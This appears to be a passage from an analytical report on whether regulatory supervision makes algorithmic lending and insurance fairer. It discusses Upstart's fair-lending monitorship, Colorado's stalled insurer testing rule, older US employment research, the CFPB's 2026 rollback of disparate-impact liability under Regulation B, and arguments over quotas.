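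The study provides good evidence that supervision makes lenders test their models, and much weaker evidence that it makes lending fairer. Black and colleagues recruited people partly through their own professional networks, and interviewed nobody from smaller lenders or state regulators. They didn't measure approvals, prices or defaults. The long fall in the unexplained racial gap in mortgage denials doesn't show that supervision made lending fairer either, because every US lender was under the same law.

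### Upstart and the fairer model

Upstart, a US company whose software decides on and prices consumer loans, was monitored by a civil rights law firm, Relman Colfax, that could recommend changes but not order them. The software uses unusual data, including where applicants went to college. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, a campaign group, argued that using college data penalised graduates of colleges that mainly serve Black or Hispanic students. Senators wrote to the company. That December Upstart agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let Relman Colfax test its model.

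Relman Colfax's last report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), describes changes that Upstart made. Before the testing began, Upstart had switched from grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores to grouping them by graduates' incomes. It adjusted the figures so that colleges where at least 80% of students belong to one racial group came out equal to other colleges on average. During the monitorship, it also began to search for alternatives whenever an impact ratio was below 0.90, a stricter trigger than the four-fifths rule.

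The monitor found no sign that individual variables were close proxies for race or sex. But Black applicants had significantly lower approval rates, and the monitor found an alternative model that would have reduced the disparity. Upstart replaced its model before that analysis was complete, so the monitor recommended a general method for choosing alternatives in future. Upstart refused to adopt a crucial part of that method, the rule for deciding when a fairer model is accurate enough.

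An invented example illustrates the disagreement. Suppose the current model is 80.0% accurate in testing, and its accuracy in real use could plausibly be from 79.0% to 81.0%. The fairer model is 79.6% accurate.

- The monitor would accept the fairer model because 79.6% is within the range in which the current model might perform anyway.
- Upstart would estimate the difference between the two models directly. If both are tested on the same applicants, an unusual sample affects them in similar ways, so the difference might be known quite precisely, at 0.3 to 0.5 points. Upstart would then reject the fairer model as less accurate.

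Upstart's comparison is the better way to tell which model is more accurate. But with enough data, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant, and the legal question is whether the alternative serves the business about as well. Upstart argued that it needs unusually accurate predictions because it depends on outside lenders and investors, who are sensitive to errors about default and early repayment. The monitor found that a fairer model would be practically as good at predicting default alone. It also expected such a model to benefit Upstart directly, although effects on the lenders and investors could hurt the company indirectly.

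The monitor acknowledged that a court might side with Upstart. It also warned that a lender that requires a fairer model to perform as well as its current one will rarely, if ever, adopt it, because the current model already does best on the chosen measure. An elaborate testing programme could then become "window-dressing". Upstart says its approach can reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify that.

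Because the monitorship was voluntary, nobody could overrule the company. It is also hard to say what caused the changes Upstart did make. The CFPB had separately required Upstart in 2020 to test its model for adverse impact and research less discriminatory alternatives, and the company changed its use of college data after public criticism but before the monitor had tested anything. The reports don't include figures on how many more Black applicants got loans as a result.

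### Colorado's testing rule for insurers

Colorado could have provided a better test, because it planned to give insurers the numerical thresholds that lenders never got. A 2021 statute, the Colorado General Assembly's *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021), prohibits insurers from using outside data or algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate. The state's insurance regulator then drafted a test for life insurers that use data such as credit scores or shopping habits. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx* set out these steps:

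1. Estimate each applicant's race from first name, surname and address.
2. Compare approval rates by race, after allowing for age, sex, smoking and the type and size of the policy.
3. Stop if the difference is not statistically significant or is below five percentage points. For prices, stop if the group pays less than 5% above the average.
4. Otherwise, find the outside data responsible, correct the problem and show that the correction worked.

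The clear thresholds would have made it harder to explain a disparity away, but they would also have allowed large relative gaps. If an insurer had rejected 10% of white applicants and 14% of otherwise similar Black applicants, the four-point gap would not have required it to do anything further, even though Black applicants were 40% more likely to be rejected.

The fourth step had a more serious flaw. To find which data caused a price gap, the insurer would fit one statistical model of its prices without race and another with race, and see whether the estimated effect of any outside variable changed. Suppose it charges everyone $1 per $1,000 of cover, plus 50 cents for a low credit score. If 60% of Black customers and 20% of white customers have low scores, Black customers pay $1.30 on average and white customers pay $1.10. If the two groups are the same size, Black customers pay 8% more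 than the overall average, which triggers the fourth step. But both models would put the effect of a low score at exactly 50 cents, because race has no separate effect on the price. The test would therefore fail to identify the credit score as the cause, even though it accounts for the whole gap.

The Colorado Division of Insurance intended to receive the first test results in April 2024, but it never put the testing rule into force. Its *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) excused life insurers from describing their tests in their reports for 2024 and 2025. A June 2026 version, summarised in ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, also covers car and health insurers and excuses all three until the regulator adopts a testing rule. Five years after the statute, there are therefore no test results under the rule to evaluate.

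InsureReinsure's *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI Governance and Framework Regulation* (2025) reports that Colorado extended its governance rule to car and health insurers in October 2025. The rule requires them to document principles for how they design, use and monitor the models it covers, and since July 2026 they have had to produce evidence of compliance on request. This may lead some insurers to test for disparities anyway, but a regulator can't use that evidence to see whether disparities are shrinking.

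Washington DC's insurance regulator, DISB, measured racial differences in car insurance costs itself. *DC Department of Insurance, Securities and Banking Reveals Findings of Study* (2024) reports that Black drivers paid 1.46 times as much as white drivers on average, based on estimated race. That figure doesn't show how much of the gap is justified, but it gives the city a baseline. Unlike Colorado, DC can find out whether its gap has changed by repeating the study.

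### What older employment rules achieved

Research on US employers comes closer to measuring outcomes, though it predates modern AI. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), the sociologists Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly studied 708 private workplaces between 1971 and 2002. They combined a survey of when each workplace adopted various diversity programmes with federal data on who its managers were.

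Diversity training and diversity ratings in managers' performance reviews did the least to increase the share of white women, Black women and Black men in management. Mentoring and networking had modest effects. The broadest gains followed when an employer made somebody responsible for results, such as by appointing a diversity manager or a committee. Training and mentoring also worked better in those workplaces. By analogy, a bias test may achieve little unless someone inside the firm has to act on it, and the fair lending teams were weak in this respect. But employers that assigned this responsibility may also have been more committed to diversity from the start.

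Federal contractors provide evidence about inspection itself. Under a 1965 presidential order, larger companies with government contracts had to write affirmative action plans with hiring goals. The Labor Department could review these companies and, in extreme cases, take away their contracts. A separate study by Kalev and Dobbin, *Enforcement of Civil Rights Law in Private Workplaces* (2006), found that these reviews had stronger and longer-lasting effects on the make-up of management than lawsuits did. This finding agrees with what lenders told Black and colleagues two decades later, and it does not rely on interviews.

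In *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (2017), the economist Conrad Miller compared workplaces that became contractors at different times. Five years after a workplace first came under the rules, the Black share of its employees had risen by 0.8 percentage points on average. The share kept rising at a similar pace after the workplace stopped being a contractor. Miller attributes this partly to employers having learned to screen applicants better.

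Miller's study is the best support in this section for premise five, because it uses real employment records and a comparison group. It is only indirect evidence for the claim about AI, though. A higher Black share of employees may come from less discrimination, wider recruitment or a preference for Black applicants, and the employment records don't show which. The effect was also modest, and the contractor rules set hiring goals, which the AI Act does not.

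### How quickly supervision can disappear

The contractor programme ended in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the 1965 order. In April 2025, another order directed federal agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of rules that include disparate-impact liability, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB finalizes rule to revise fair lending enforcement* (2026).

The CFPB had started even earlier, with an internal memo that, according to Black and colleagues, ruled out assessing lenders for bias on statistical evidence alone. This ended most of its disparate impact reviews, because disparate impact usually shows up only in statistics. Congress had not changed the law, and no regulation had yet been amended. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the agency confirmed the change in spring 2026, telling Congress that it now looks for direct evidence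 of intentional discrimination.

The formal change followed on 22 April 2026, when the CFPB published a final rule removing disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements ECOA and had recognised it since 1977. The rule takes effect on 21 July. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, the agency received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. Under the rule, a neutral criterion violates the regulation only if it works as a proxy for a protected characteristic and the lender designed or applied it with that intention.

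The CFPB's main argument is that the text of ECOA, unlike that of the Fair Housing Act, does not provide for liability based on effects. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), replies that for 50 years regulators and courts read ECOA as allowing such liability, and that Congress amended the statute several times without objecting. The courts will decide, and they no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute. Fair housing groups sued in Washington in May 2026. According to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026), the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed a second case in October. NCLC's lawyers represent the plaintiffs in the second case, and Relman Colfax is among the firms in the first. Neither court appears to have ruled yet.

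Mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, although the US housing department has proposed repealing its regulation on such claims. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) predicts that the rule will have its largest effects on credit cards, personal loans, car loans and some small-business credit. Most of Upstart's consumer loans fall into these categories. Some state laws, such as New York's, still cover disparate impact in lending, but a law that borrowers enforce by suing works differently from regular examinations by federal regulators.

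No study has yet shown whether lenders have cut their testing. Some may continue because borrowers can still sue, states can investigate, and a later administration could restore the old rule. Miller's findings give some reason to hope that habits outlast the rules that created them. But a lender has to pay for a new search for alternatives with every new model, so lenders would probably drop this habit more easily than employers would drop a better way of screening job applicants.

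Supervision relies on officials' discretion, so examiners could raise their expectations as models became more complex, without waiting for Congress, but their successors could drop those expectations just as easily. Because examinations are confidential, outsiders may not notice that they have become less demanding. Publishing each lender's disparities every year would make weaker supervision easier to notice, even if publication alone doesn't change much.

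### Does disparate-impact liability lead to quotas?

Opponents of disparate-impact liability argue that it can itself cause discrimination. If a firm can lose a lawsuit over a statistical gap without intending to discriminate, its safest course may be to close the gap by treating people differently according to race. The lender in the example could raise its ratio from 0.75 to 0.90 by lowering its cut-off for Black applicants. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor warned in 1988, in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust*, that employers might adopt quotas to avoid expensive litigation. The April 2025 order makes the same argument and adds that such liability violates the US Constitution.

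Firms do have this incentive, and a numerical threshold strengthens it because a firm just below 0.90 knows exactly how much it has to raise its figure. The Meta settlement comes close to what the opponents describe, since it set numerical targets for the race and sex of the people who saw housing adverts. When the Supreme Court upheld disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, it also cautioned that court orders imposing racial targets or quotas could raise difficult constitutional questions.

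A lender can legally keep its model despite a gap in approval rates if no fairer alternative would serve a legitimate need about as well, and lenders seem to rely heavily on that defence. In the interviews, lenders mostly protect accuracy rather than give it up to equalise approval rates, which suggests that fear of liability has not pushed them towards quotas. Some accept no loss of performance, executives can refuse fairer models, and many modellers aren't allowed to see racial data. Upstart kept its standard of accuracy even while a civil rights firm was examining its model.

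The economist Jonathan Leonard found in *What Promises Are Worth* (1985) that federal contractors that set higher hiring goals hired more women and minority workers, but fell well short of what they had promised. The goals therefore didn't work like strict quotas.

This evidence is weaker for firms that no one interviewed, and lenders have an obvious reason to hide any quotas from researchers. Repayment records would be a better test. If a lender had lowered its standard for Black applicants, those it only just approved should default more often than white applicants who only just qualified. If they default less often, the lender is holding Black applicants to a higher standard and could approve more of them without making riskier loans than it already does.
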